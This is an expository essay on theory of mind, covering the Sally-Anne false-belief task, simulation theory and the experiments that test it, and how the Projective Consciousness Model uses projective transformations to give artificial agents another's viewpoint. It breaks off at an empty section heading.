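# Theory of mind by simulation in artificial agents: taking another's perspective with projective transformations, and planning with false beliefs

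## What it takes to attribute a belief to someone else

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to predict from them what those others will do. The term dates from 1978, when the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this capacity. Researchers have since looked for it in infants, autistic children and machines. One way for a machine to do something similar is to re-describe its own picture of the world from another agent's position, then work out what it would do there. David Rudrauf, Grégoire Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues have built a family of simulated agents that do this with the geometry of perspective drawing, based on a theory of consciousness called the Projective Consciousness Model (PCM). Any such agent faces a harder problem when it must attribute a belief that it knows to be wrong,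 an ability classically tested in small children with a puppet show.

### The Sally-Anne task

A child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her chocolate.

The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the chocolate. The child knows that it is in the box and has to set that knowledge aside. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first task of this kind in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later for use with autistic children. Four-year-olds tend to get it right and younger children tend to fail, according to *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000).

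Moving the chocolate makes the place where Sally believes it to be, *b*, differ from the place where it really is, *w*. In reply to Premack and Woodruff, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others explained why this difference is needed. If the chocolate had stayed in the basket, a child who understood Sally's mind would predict that she looks there, but so would a child who simply expected people to go where the chocolate is. The first child predicts *b* and the second predicts *w*, so their answers differ only when *b* and *w* differ. In that case, a correct prediction shows that the child is tracking Sally's belief and not just the chocolate.

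Bloom and German accept this logic but still think psychologists rely on the task too heavily. A child can fail it for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. She must follow a story with two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version with no beliefs in it, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the photograph shows. An experimenter therefore learns rather little from a failure. Success is more informative, and Bloom and German grant that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be "big news". With a machine, even success has to be checked, because a programmer can write "Sally believes: basket" into the agent by hand, and the agent will then predict Sally's search correctly without having worked out anything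 about her.

Some researchers dispute the age of four. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness*, cite non-verbal experiments as evidence that children understand false beliefs at fifteen months or earlier. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the infant findings are contentious, and most researchers still think children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years.

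### Orders and levels

Psychologists disagree about what "theory of mind" should mean. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024), which consulted a panel of researchers, recommends "mentalizing" as the term for the general ability. It reserves "theory of mind" for one way of exercising that ability, applying everyday knowledge about how minds work, and 80% of the panel agreed. Work on artificial agents has mostly kept the older, broader sense, which is useful here because it names the ability without specifying the mechanism. An agent might predict that Sally will look in the basket by applying a rule about people who have not seen an object move. Or, as in simulation theory, it might run its own decision-making on the inputs Sally has had.

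The order of theory of mind counts how deeply the attributions nest. At order 0, an agent attributes no mental states and expects Sally to go where the chocolate is. At order 1, it attributes mental states to others, such as Sally's belief that the chocolate is in the basket. At order 2, it attributes order-1 reasoning to someone else, so it can reason that Anne expects Sally to look in the basket because Anne has worked out what Sally thinks. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for immersive psychological research* that an order-1 agent has to treat everyone else as order 0, since crediting another agent with theory of mind would be a second-order thought. An order-2 agent can treat the other as order 0 or order 1, so it has to find out which applies. The nesting can in principle go on without end,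 though their agents stop at order 2.

The levels of perspective-taking are a separate scale that concerns sight. Level 1 is working out *whether* another person can see a thing, and level 2 is working out *how* it looks from where they are. In the standard example of level 1, an experimenter holds up a card with a cat on the child's side and a dog on the other, and three-year-olds can say that the adult opposite sees the dog. For level 2, the experimenter lays a picture of a turtle flat on the table, the right way up for the child, and children of the same age cannot say that the adult sees the turtle upside down (recounted in Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013, *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*). The textbook level 2 case for adults is a numeral on a table that is a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other.

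The two levels seem to involve different computations, as well as developing at different ages. People can judge whether someone sees an object by tracing a line from that person's eyes to the object and checking that nothing is in the way. Adults find this no harder when the other person faces a different direction from their own. Judging how a numeral looks to someone gets harder as the angle between the two viewpoints grows, which Surtees and colleagues take to mean that people mentally rotate themselves into the other's position. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, had 163 four-year-olds choose the picture that a photographer would get from a given spot. The children's performance did not worsen steadily with angle. They did best when the photographer shared their viewpoint, worst when the photographer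 stood at 90 degrees to it, and in between when the photographer stood on the opposite side of the table.

The two PCM papers fold all of this into one developmental sequence of six levels, which comes from a workbook for teaching autistic children.

| Level | What one grasps about the other person | Example | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether they can see a thing | The adult sees the dog on the far side of the card | 1 |
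| 2 | How the thing looks to them | The adult sees the turtle upside down | 1 |
| 3 | That knowing takes evidence | To know what a box holds, a person has to look inside | 1 |
| 4 | What they will do on a true belief | Someone who knows that the box holds a thing she wants goes to the box | 1 |
| 5 | What they will do on a false belief | Sally looks in the basket | 1 |
| 6 | What they believe about other people's beliefs | Anne expects Sally to look in the basket | 2 |

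The steps between the rows are unequal. Levels 1 and 2 concern what a person sees now, whereas levels 3 and up concern what the person knows, which depends on what they have seen before. By Dennett's argument, passing level 4 proves little by itself, because an agent can do so at order 0 by noting where the wanted object is. Counting levels 1 and 2 as theory of mind at all is also generous. Ding and colleagues warn against treating a child's level-2 score as a measure of her general theory of mind.

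### World models, frames, beliefs and plans

To ask the same things of an artificial agent takes four ideas from robotics and decision theory.

A *world model* is an agent's internal representation of what exists, where it is and how it changes. A robot in Sally's room might store a basket at one pair of coordinates, a box at another, a chocolate inside the box, and the fact that things stay where they are unless somebody moves them. The PCM agents store every object and every agent as a solid shape in ordinary three-dimensional space, using coordinates that don't depend on any agent's point of view.

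A *frame* is a choice of origin and axes from which to describe those positions. Suppose the basket stands three metres ahead of the robot and one metre to its left, and a second robot faces the first from six metres away. In the second robot's frame, the basket is also three metres ahead, but one metre to the *right*. Simple arithmetic converts either description into the other. The PCM converts between frames with a projective transformation, which also makes near things large and far things small.

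In most of this work, a *belief* is a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world. When Sally leaves the room, she might assign 0.95 to the chocolates being in the basket and 0.05 to the box, since someone could move them. The robot that watched Anne assigns 0 to the basket and 1 to the box. Sally's belief counts as false because she gives most of the probability to a state that the robot takes to be untrue. When she opens the basket and finds it empty, she revises her probabilities to match the robot's. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes Bayesian methods, which keep such probabilities and revise them with each observation, as the mainstream way of handling uncertainty about other minds. The order-2 agents of 2021 hold a simple belief of this kind, only about whether the other agent reasons at order 0 or order 1.

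*Planning* by look-ahead means simulating possible sequences of moves before making one. The planning depth is the number of steps the agent simulates. In the 2021 paper Rudrauf and colleagues have the agent compute a cost for each imagined step and average the costs over the sequence,

(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n,

after which it picks the sequence with the lowest average and carries out only the first move. Then it looks at the world again.

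An agent that plans more moves ahead, or at greater depth, can find routes that a shallower search misses. Suppose a robot on a grid is two squares from a charger, with a wall on the square between, and tries to minimize its average straight-line distance from the charger over the moves it plans. If it stands still, the distance remains 2. To get round the wall, it must sidestep, which increases the distance to about 2.2, and then step forward, which reduces it to about 1.4. At depth 1, the robot compares 2.2 with 2 and never moves. At depth 2, it compares an average of 1.8 with 2 and sets off. However, the number of possible sequences multiplies with depth. With five possible moves, there are 125 sequences at depth 3, and an agent that must also predict a rival's reply at each step has even more to compute.

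### Seeing, believing and choosing

With these pieces, we can separate three tasks that discussions of perspective-taking often treat as one: seeing the world from another position, knowing what another agent believes, and choosing an action that takes that belief into account.

When Sally comes back through the door, a robot in the room can change reference frames to work out that, from the doorway, the basket is on the left, the box is on the right, and both lids are shut. The robot may do this flawlessly, but the view from the doorway is the same whether Anne moved the chocolate or left it alone. Sally's belief depends on what she saw before she went out and what happened after, and the robot can't get either from the present view.

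A viewpoint in this sense does not require a mind. Surtees and colleagues point out that a book can be to the front and left of a chair, just as it can be to the front and left of a person. The robot could compute the chair's frame as easily as Sally's, even though a chair has no beliefs.

If the robot is told what Sally believes and wants the chocolate for itself, it correctly predicts that she will go to the basket. It still has to decide whether to go to the box at once, wait until her back is turned, or stay away from the box to avoid revealing where the chocolate is. That decision also depends on the robot's own goals, the distances, and how many steps ahead it can simulate both Sally and itself.

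Small children can have one of these abilities without another. Bloom and German describe an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, with a parent either present or out of the room. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards the shelf if the parent had missed the event. So they adjusted their actions to what someone else knew, some two years before children usually pass the Sally-Anne task. Ignorance is easier to deal with than false belief, and the experiment does not prove that two-year-olds represent beliefs as such. But it does make it hard to argue that an agent must master each of the three tasks before it can master the next.

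Of the three abilities, seeing from another's viewpoint seems the most open to exact treatment, yet Cole, Millett and colleagues (2020) complained in *Perspective-Taking* that psychology had no formal description of what it means to represent that viewpoint. The PCM offers one, and its agents use it to predict others and to plan. The remaining questions are how far the first ability helps an agent with the other two, and what else the agent needs to plan around a belief it knows to be false.

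## Simulation theory and the experiments that test it on people

According to simulation theory, people understand one another by running their own mental processes on inputs that fit the other person's situation. A chess player, for example, can try to predict her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's pieces and aims, and seeing what she would play. The PCM agents' method comes from this theory. If the theory is right about people, imagining oneself in someone's position should help predict what they will do.

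The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal set out the modern version of simulation theory in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an influential defender from 1989. Gordon traces the idea to what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) surveys the theory in detail. Gordon revised it with Luca Barlassina in 2017, so it describes the theory from a proponent's perspective.

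### Deciding in someone else's place

According to simulation theory, a child predicts where Sally will look for her chocolate by pretending to believe that it is in the basket and to want it. The child feeds this pretend belief and desire into the process she uses for her own decisions, which produces a decision to look in the basket. The process runs off-line, meaning that its output does not reach her muscles, so the child attributes the decision to Sally instead of acting on it.

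According to theory-theory, the child reaches the same prediction by inference. She has general knowledge about minds, most of it tacit, which includes something like this law: if a person wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, that person will decide to do it. The child knows what Sally wants and believes, applies the law, and concludes that Sally will go to the basket. Some theory-theorists think children work out such laws as scientists do, by testing hypotheses against evidence. Others think the core of the theory is innate.

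Simulationists argue that people don't need a stored law describing how others decide, because they can use their own decision-making system to predict it. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two critics of simulation theory, compare the two options to ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate the behaviour from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and run a simulation. Someone simulating another person doesn't have to build a model, because her own mind can serve as one.

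Both methods yield "basket", so we cannot infer from a correct answer which one the child used. It is also not obvious what makes a process a simulation. Goldman proposed that a simulated mental state must resemble the state it stands for, and that this resemblance must be one of its functions. Susan Hurley objected that someone might produce the resembling state by reasoning from a rich theory, which is what simulation theory denies we do. She therefore required the simulator to *reuse* the mechanism that normally produces such states. Goldman replied that reuse is not enough either, since picturing the Golden Gate Bridge reuses the visual system but does not simulate someone looking at a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition requires both resemblance and reuse. By that standard, a program that predicts Sally's action by calling its own planner with her beliefs comes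 closer to simulating her than one that looks up a rule about where people search, even if their predictions are always the same.

Heal makes a narrower claim than Goldman, that simulation works where one thought leads rationally to another. If you want sushi and believe that a certain restaurant delivers it, I can work out what you will do by imagining that I want and believe the same. But if you have taken a drug, I need to know something about the drug to predict what you will feel, because imagining that I have taken it will not tell me. Heal also thinks we can know by reason alone that simulation has a substantial role in understanding people, whereas Goldman treats this as a question for cognitive science. Experiments therefore bear much more directly on his version than on hers.

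Goldman also counts mirroring, a more automatic process, as simulation. Certain neurons in a macaque's brain fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so, and human brains seem to have similar mechanisms for actions, pain and disgust. Mirroring is a poor candidate for explaining the Sally-Anne task, even if it helps people understand a visible grasp or grimace, because the child has to say what Sally will do before Sally moves. The psychologist Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, suggested a test for the monkeys. An experimenter sees an apple on a table, someone removes it behind a screen while only the monkey is watching, and the experimenter then reaches for the place where it was. If mirror neurons respond to the experimenter's reason for reaching, they should fire even though no apple is there. Saxe also pointed out that the brain regions people use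 when reading about a character's beliefs are different from those of the mirror system.

### Whether the simulator has to look inward

Goldman and Gordon disagree about what happens after the simulation produces its output. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. On Goldman's 2006 account, someone simulating Tom works out what else he believes in three stages. She first imagines believing both things and uses her own reasoning to reach the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. She then introspects and detects that this state is a *belief*. Finally, she judges that Tom has that belief. To do this, she needs the concept of belief and a faculty that sorts her own mental states into types.

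Gordon thinks she needs neither. In his version she imagines being Tom, as an actor becomes a character, rather than imagining herself in Tom's situation and then attributing the result to him. Gordon calls this "a recentering of my egocentric map". In that role she does not need to inspect her mind for beliefs. She asks whether Fido enjoys watching television, finds that in the imagined world he does, and reports this as what Tom believes. Gordon takes this idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed that we usually find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true.

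Critics of Gordon reply that being in a state is different from judging that someone else is in it. Lisa may feel disgust when she sees John's face without thinking that John is disgusted. Gordon accepts the difference but denies that everyday understanding usually involves the judgement. In 2013 Goldman and a co-author similarly suggested that infants who seem to expect someone to search in the wrong place are imagining the world as that person takes it to be, without attributing a belief to anyone.

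Peter Carruthers objects to both Goldman's and Gordon's accounts. If understanding others depends on introspection, as Goldman holds, there should be people or animals that can introspect but cannot read other minds, and Carruthers finds none. Gordon's routine seems to work only for beliefs. Asking myself whether it will rain tells me whether I believe it will, but not whether I am afraid of it or intend to stay indoors.

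Gordon's account of false beliefs seems to me the more attractive, but also the less complete. It explains how a child could arrive at "the chocolate is in the basket" without any concept of belief. But she also knows that the chocolate is in the box, and she has to look there if she wants it herself. So she needs some way to record that the sentence about the basket was true only inside the simulation.

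### Egocentric errors

Simulationists call this separation quarantine. The child must keep her own knowledge of the box out of the pretend inputs, or she will predict that Sally will look there. She must also keep the pretend belief about the basket from affecting where she herself looks.

Keeping one's own beliefs out of a simulation takes effort, so simulation theory predicts that people will often attribute their own knowledge, desires and beliefs to others. Both adults and children do overestimate how much of their knowledge other people share, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Lee Ross and colleagues found a similar bias in 1977 when they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Students who agreed thought 60% of their fellow students would agree too, while those who refused thought 27% would.

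Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, count the curse of knowledge as strong evidence for simulation. A theory-theorist can accommodate it by adding a rule that other people mostly believe what I believe. Simulation theory needs no such rule, because a simulator starts with her own beliefs and makes the error when she fails to change them. Even Saxe, who rejects simulation theory, agrees that it easily explains the curse of knowledge.

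### Errors that a simulator should not make

Saxe uses a different kind of mistake to argue against the theory. She compares understanding people with predicting where an inflated tube will land when it shoots off the end of a spiral water slide. Someone who tests this with a scale model will make errors that scatter around the right answer. People who answer from intuition tend to draw a path that keeps curving in the direction of the slide, and almost nobody draws one that curves the other way. This consistent error suggests that they are applying a mistaken theory of motion. Stich and Nichols had earlier used the same argument against simulation theory, and Saxe gathered cases in which people's errors about minds also consistently lean one way.

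Her best example comes from an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A four-year-old and an observer sit in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow ones. They watch someone move a bead from the red-and-green dish into an opaque bag, keeping the bead hidden. The child knows that the bead is green, but the observer can only know that it is red or green. When asked what colour the observer thinks it is, most children answer "red", and none answers "yellow".

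If the child were simulating the observer correctly, she would conclude that the observer is unsure. If she were failing to keep her own knowledge out of the simulation, she would say "green". She would say "red" if she had a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. Saxe concludes that simulationists cannot just blame bad inputs, because they must still explain why the inputs are bad in this particular way.

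Short and Riggs try to explain the mistake by simulation. On their account, the child knows that the bead is green and that it came from the dish with red and green beads. To simulate the observer, she marks the fact that it is green "ignore", which ought to leave "red or green" as the answer. But a four-year-old has only crude control over her own thinking, so she also suppresses "green" as a possible answer and is left with "red". She doesn't consider yellow because she still has the fact about the dish. This explanation fits the results as well as Saxe's rule does. If Short and Riggs are right, children should outgrow the mistake by gaining finer control over what they suppress. If Saxe is right, they should outgrow it by learning that ignorance and error are different things. Short and Riggs report no experiment that tests which explanation is correct.

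Adults' errors in predicting other people are harder for simulation theory to explain. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, an experimenter told participants to give a learner what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 of 40 continued to the strongest shock. Fourteen Yale psychology students, given a full description of the set-up, had estimated that between 0 and 3% would do so. The students were presumably as prone to obey as anyone else. Saxe argues that if they had used their own minds to simulate the participants' situation, the result should not have surprised them.

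Short and Riggs reply that a person's biases don't enter a simulation unless something triggers them. The Yale students, they argue, were calm and had no man in a white coat telling them to continue, so their own tendency to obey wasn't triggered. They explain a case raised by Stich and Nichols in the same way. Ross and colleagues told people that they were unusually good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fakes, then explained that the scores were bogus, but people went on believing them. Stich and Nichols asked their students to predict this outcome, and the students were wrong more often than right. Short and Riggs point out that observers who watched such a session through a one-way mirror also kept believing the bogus scores, so being close to the events seems to trigger the bias.

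But nobody asked those observers to predict anything, and sharing a bias is different from predicting it. Milgram also had hidden observers who knew all about the experiment, and they were often incredulous as they watched the shocks increase. Short and Riggs answer that even these observers were under far less pressure than the participants. That may be so, but if only someone under the same pressure can simulate the participants properly, simulation will be of little use for predicting how people behave under pressure.

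The reply seems to me to fail for one of Saxe's cases. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often each was responsible for various good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. They expected their spouses to claim more of the credit and less of the blame, but people claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good. Short and Riggs suggest that people remember their own deeds best and so claim too much of everything, and that their spouses failed to simulate this. But leaving out that bias should lead a spouse to expect a fair answer, and these spouses expected a self-serving one. Undergraduates who had never met the couples expected self-serving answers even more strongly, and when Kruger and Gilovich asked them why, 83% cited motivated bias. Short and Riggs are right that a person can describe a prediction in theoretical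 terms without having used a theory to make it, but in this case the theory people cite predicts exactly the mistake they make.

Nichols and Stich later softened their position and proposed that people probably simulate where their predictions are accurate and use another method where they are inaccurate. Saxe rejects this compromise, arguing that a rough theory of how minds work is useful because it is usually right, so accurate predictions don't show that a person is simulating.

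### Where the pretend inputs come from

Saxe's argument also shows a gap in the simulation procedure. The child has to know what Sally believes before she can run her own decision-making on those beliefs, and it is not clear that she can find this out by simulating.

An experiment by Jean Burr and Barbara Hofer shows how simulation can fail. They gave three-year-olds pairs of objects that differed only in how they felt, such as cups of warm and cold water, or only in how they looked, such as a clean and a dirty sock. One puppet could look but not touch, because its hands were stuck in its back pockets. The other wore a blindfold and could only touch. The children performed at chance when asked what each puppet could find out, even though they had just looked at the objects without touching them, touched them without looking, and copied the puppets' actions. If reusing one's own perceptual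 and motor abilities were enough to work out what someone else can learn, these children should have been able to do it. They seemed instead to assume that any contact with an object reveals everything about it.

Simulationists answer that the simulator usually doesn't have to work out the inputs. By default, she attributes her own current states to the other person, which works well enough between people who share a situation, and she adjusts only where she notices a relevant difference. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because to adjust for Sally's absence, the child must understand that someone who was out of the room does not know what happened there. Saxe therefore favours a hybrid, in which a naive theory of mind sets up the simulation and constrains how it runs. She thinks that this can explain all the errors, but that it loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

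Some philosophers have argued that simulation *is* theory under another name. In 1987 Daniel Dennett gave the example of pretending to be a suspension bridge in a strong wind. How I imagine myself moving depends on how much physics I know. He asked why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that it is different because I am much more like you than like a bridge. I can find out what follows from your beliefs by letting the same process run in me, without knowing how it works. Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that I must then be assuming that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that, just as salt can dissolve without any knowledge of chemistry being involved, simulation requires the likeness to exist but doesn't require the simulator to know about it.

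I find this convincing for similar minds, but Heal and Goldman concede that a simulator who is radically unlike her target needs a theory. Two copies of one program can predict each other by running themselves. A program that predicts a person by running its own planner falls between that case and Dennett's bridge.

In the 1990s, supporters of the two accounts saw little middle ground. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1995) called theory-theory and off-line simulation mutually exclusive and the only plausible proposals available. The consensus now is that people use both, though nobody has established what role each plays.

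### Gordon's revision

Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, gives a new answer to the question of inputs. He suggests that we start from facts about the world, not from anyone's beliefs about it. I plan using facts, such as that there is a puddle in the path, without needing to label them as facts according to me. When I see someone else step aside, I can use the same unlabelled fact to explain that she did so because there was a puddle. I keep the inputs as they were and don't infer her belief from mine. Gordon calls this agent-neutral coding.

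This builds on inverse planning, an idea from research on vision in which an observer starts from an action and searches for the goals and reasons that would have produced it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed the idea in 2009 as a form of theory-theory, in which the observer works with a model of how people plan, though they granted that a simulation account would also fit their data. Gordon argues instead that the observer uses her own planning system in reverse while it is also producing her own actions. He supports this with experiments in which watching someone else's movement interferes with one's own.

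In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, an earlier chapter, Gordon proposes that when the system switches from oneself to another person, it should keep its inputs and modify them as needed. Clearing them all would discard good information, since most people avoid puddles for the same reason we do, and keeping them all unchanged would make it impossible to allow for differences between people. He compares modifying the inputs to video compression, where each frame begins as a copy of the previous one and the software encodes only the changes.

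The simplest modification is a correction for position. A bear that is coming towards me is less threatening to a stranger watching from a distance. I can understand the stranger's calm by imagining myself where he is standing, because the bear looks less threatening to me from there too. I change only my viewpoint on the world we share, and I don't need to suppose that he has an unusual mind.

Simulating someone's ignorance takes a different operation from imagining myself in their position. Suppose a man engrossed in his phone walks into a puddle. Imagining myself where he is does not explain this, because the puddle is in plain view from there. I have to leave the puddle out of the planning I do on his behalf, while still using it in my own. Gordon calls this decoupling, and it closely resembles the "ignore" mark in Short and Riggs's account of the beads.

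Simulating a false belief requires replacing a fact as well as decoupling it. In Gordon's version of the Sally-Anne task, someone leaves her treasure in one place and it ends up in another while she is away. To predict where she will look, I must decouple the fact about where the treasure is now and substitute an "as if" fact, that it is still where she left it. If I want to steal the treasure, my own planning must still use the real location.

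Gordon can use this ordering to answer another of Saxe's arguments. Children can reason about desires and perceptions that differ from their own at least a year before they can do the same for beliefs. Since they have had beliefs and desires of their own all along, Saxe inferred that they must at first lack the concept of belief. Gordon can reply that they lack the extra steps. On his account, I can treat others as knowing what I know without changing the inputs, but I have to change them to attribute ignorance or false belief. He thinks this also explains why some animals and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief, while none can attribute belief but not knowledge.

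In Gordon's scheme, changing viewpoint gives an agent only the positional correction. It does not disconnect a fact or supply the "as if" fact. The scheme also makes quarantine more pressing. If one planning system works for me and for the treasure's owner at the same time, it must hold two locations for one treasure without confusing them, and Gordon does not describe what prevents the confusion.

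### How an angle slows people down

Of Gordon's corrections, the positional one shows most clearly in experiments, where adults find level-2 judgements harder as the angle between viewpoints grows. Surtees and colleagues give a simulationist explanation, that people mentally rotate themselves to the other position. If people instead applied a rule such as "from across the table, a 6 looks like a 9", the task should be no harder at one angle than at another.

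The effect of angle therefore favours simulation, at least for adults. The four-year-olds whom Ding and colleagues tested showed no such steady decline, so young children may do the task differently. The result also concerns how things look, not what people believe. A person could work out the view from Sally's chair by mentally turning themselves round, but work out Sally's belief about the chocolate by applying a rule.

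Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, argue more generally that response times show how hard a task is, not how people do it. They put more weight on errors. In one study they cite, people who had recently imagined another viewpoint sometimes responded with their hands as if they still occupied it, even though the task now called for their own. In another, people who had taken someone's visual perspective made guesses closer to that person's guesses on unrelated questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. These are signs that another viewpoint leaks into people's own behaviour, as simulation theory would predict. Samuel and colleagues wanted to know whether a false belief leaks in the same way.

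### A ball in a sandbox

They distinguished three accounts. On the standard view, which they call belief-representation, I store "Sally believes that the chocolate is in the basket" as a fact about Sally, and it has no effect on where I look myself. If I instead simulate her belief, I temporarily have something very like that belief myself, which could bias my own search towards the basket. On the third account, I store the belief as a fact about Sally but also predict her reach, and the predicted movement interferes with mine. If people's searches were biased towards the place where someone else wrongly thinks an object is, that would count against the standard view, but it would not show which of the other two is right.

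To measure such a pull, the researchers used a trough of sand a metre long. Two people, a participant and an "agent", watched an experimenter bury a ping-pong ball. On false-belief trials, the agent then left the room, and the experimenter moved the ball 50 centimetres while only the participant watched. On comparison trials, the agent saw the ball move before leaving, so the agent went out and came back in both cases. The experimenter then asked the participant to mark in the sand where she thought the ball was. She knew where it was, and nobody asked her about the agent's belief. If that belief had no influence on her, she should have marked the same spot in both cases.

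The first experiment had 34 participants. Before each search on a false-belief trial, the agent faced away from the trough and the experimenter asked the participant about the agent's glove: what colour it was on one trial, and which hand it was on in the other. The researchers expected the question about the hand to lead the participant to take the agent's physical perspective and so strengthen any pull. The second experiment, with 34 new participants, dropped the questions.

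| Experiment | Participants | Shift in the marks on false-belief trials | Participants who shifted towards the agent's location | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after the colour question | 34 | 1.1 cm towards it | 23 | 0.014 |
| 1, after the hand question | the same 34 | 0.3 cm away from it | 17 | 0.46 |
| 2, no question | 34 | 1.0 cm towards it | 24 | 0.019 |
| 3, participant does not know where the ball is | 64 | 3.1 cm away from it | 24 | 0.21 |

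The pull appeared twice, but it was only about the width of a finger, less than the width of the ball. It was missing where the researchers had expected it to be strongest, and they found no significant effect when they pooled the two conditions of the first experiment. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, were about 1.3 and 2.5 in favour of the pull, below the minimum of 3 that the researchers had set for convincing evidence.

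The researchers suspected that participants' knowledge of the true location might be masking an effect of the agent's belief, so they withheld it in the third experiment. The experimenter drew a curtain and told both people that the ball had not moved. Once the agent had left the room, she told the participant that it had moved, but not where. On the comparison trials, both people were told that the ball had moved. Participants' guesses were on average slightly further from where the agent believed the ball was, although not knowing the true location might have led them to guess closer to it. The Bayes factor favoured no effect by about 3.5 to 1, short of the researchers' standard of 6 to 1. Only this experiment was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted its design before the researchers collected the data.

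Samuel and colleagues conclude that the results together fit the standard view better than simulation, and that the earlier effects may have been flukes. I would put it more weakly, because the third experiment was not a repeat of the other two. They note that participants in the first two had a belief about where the ball was, which a simulated belief could have distorted. In the third, participants were only guessing, and guessing may not draw on beliefs in the same way. These participants had also only heard that the ball had moved, and might not have trusted the experimenter. Repeating the second experiment with 64 people would have better tested whether the one-centimetre shift is real.

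Even a secure null result would be compatible with most of simulation theory. Goldman's version already requires quarantine, which means keeping simulated beliefs separate from one's own, and a simulator who did this well would show no pull towards the other person's belief. The result would count against the idea that adults automatically simulate the beliefs of everyone around them and let those beliefs affect what they do. In a recent online version of the task by Speiger and colleagues, participants' marks did shift towards the other person's false location, but only after a block of trials in which they deliberately took that person's perspective. Chimpanzees showed a clearer effect in a 2022 study by Lurz and others. When they searched for food that they had seen someone move, their searches were biased towards the place where a less well-informed onlooker thought it was.

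Samuel and colleagues speculate that simulation is the older ability. They suggest that people still use it for spatial viewpoints and emotions, but by default represent beliefs as facts about whoever holds them. They add that nested beliefs would be awkward to simulate, because if John believes that Mary believes something, pretending to be John seems to require pretending to be Mary too. If they are right, evidence that people mentally rotate themselves to work out what Sally sees does not show that they infer her beliefs the same way.

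## How a projective transformation gives an agent another's point of view

In Gordon's account, the simplest correction a simulator can make is to change position while keeping the facts the same. The PCM computes this correction. To get the view from a given place, a PCM agent re-describes its viewpoint-free map relative to that place, then shrinks distant things, as in a perspective drawing. To get another agent's view, it repeats these steps from that agent's position.

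### Two robots and a ball

Suppose robots A and B face each other across a field, 50 metres apart. A ball lies 10 metres ahead of A and 2 metres to its right.

A first converts positions from its own frame to B's. In A's frame, the origin is A's centre, and x, y and z are metres to the right, up and ahead, so the ball is at (2, 0, 10). In B's frame, which uses B's right and forward directions, the ball is at (−2, 0, 40). Changing frames only shifts and turns the axes, so the distances between objects don't change.

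The projective step comes next. It divides all three coordinates by one number, which grows with the distance ahead:

(x, y, z) → (x, y, z) / (cz + 1)

The constant c sets how much things shrink with distance, and Rudrauf and colleagues interpret 1/c as a depth of field. With c = 0.1, the divisor for the ball is 2 in A's frame and 5 in B's.

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's position after the change of frame | (2, 0, 10) | (−2, 0, 40) |
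| Divisor, cz + 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ball's position after the projective step | (1, 0, 5) | (−0.4, 0, 8) |
| Lengths across the line of sight shrink to | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Short lengths along the line of sight shrink to | 1/4 | 1/25 |
| Volume of a small object shrinks to | 1/16 | 1/625 |

Lengths along the line of sight shrink faster than lengths across it. A stick that points away from A and runs from 10 to 11 metres ahead ends up running from 5 to about 5.24 metres, so it is roughly a quarter of its real length. At the ball's distance from A, a volume shrinks to 1/2 in each of the two directions across the line of sight and to 1/4 along it, which leaves 1/16 of its real size. In general, the fraction left is 1/(cz + 1)⁴.

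The result is still three-dimensional, unlike a photograph. A cube becomes a truncated pyramid with its larger face towards the viewer, and it gets flatter as it recedes. The new depth of anything ahead of A stays below 1/c, so with c = 0.1 everything ahead of A fits into a slab ten units deep. If two rails run straight ahead, one metre to either side of A, then after the projective step they lie half a unit to either side at the ball's distance and a fifth of a unit at 40 metres. They converge towards a single point at depth 10, which is the vanishing point of a perspective drawing.

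### Why this matrix and no other

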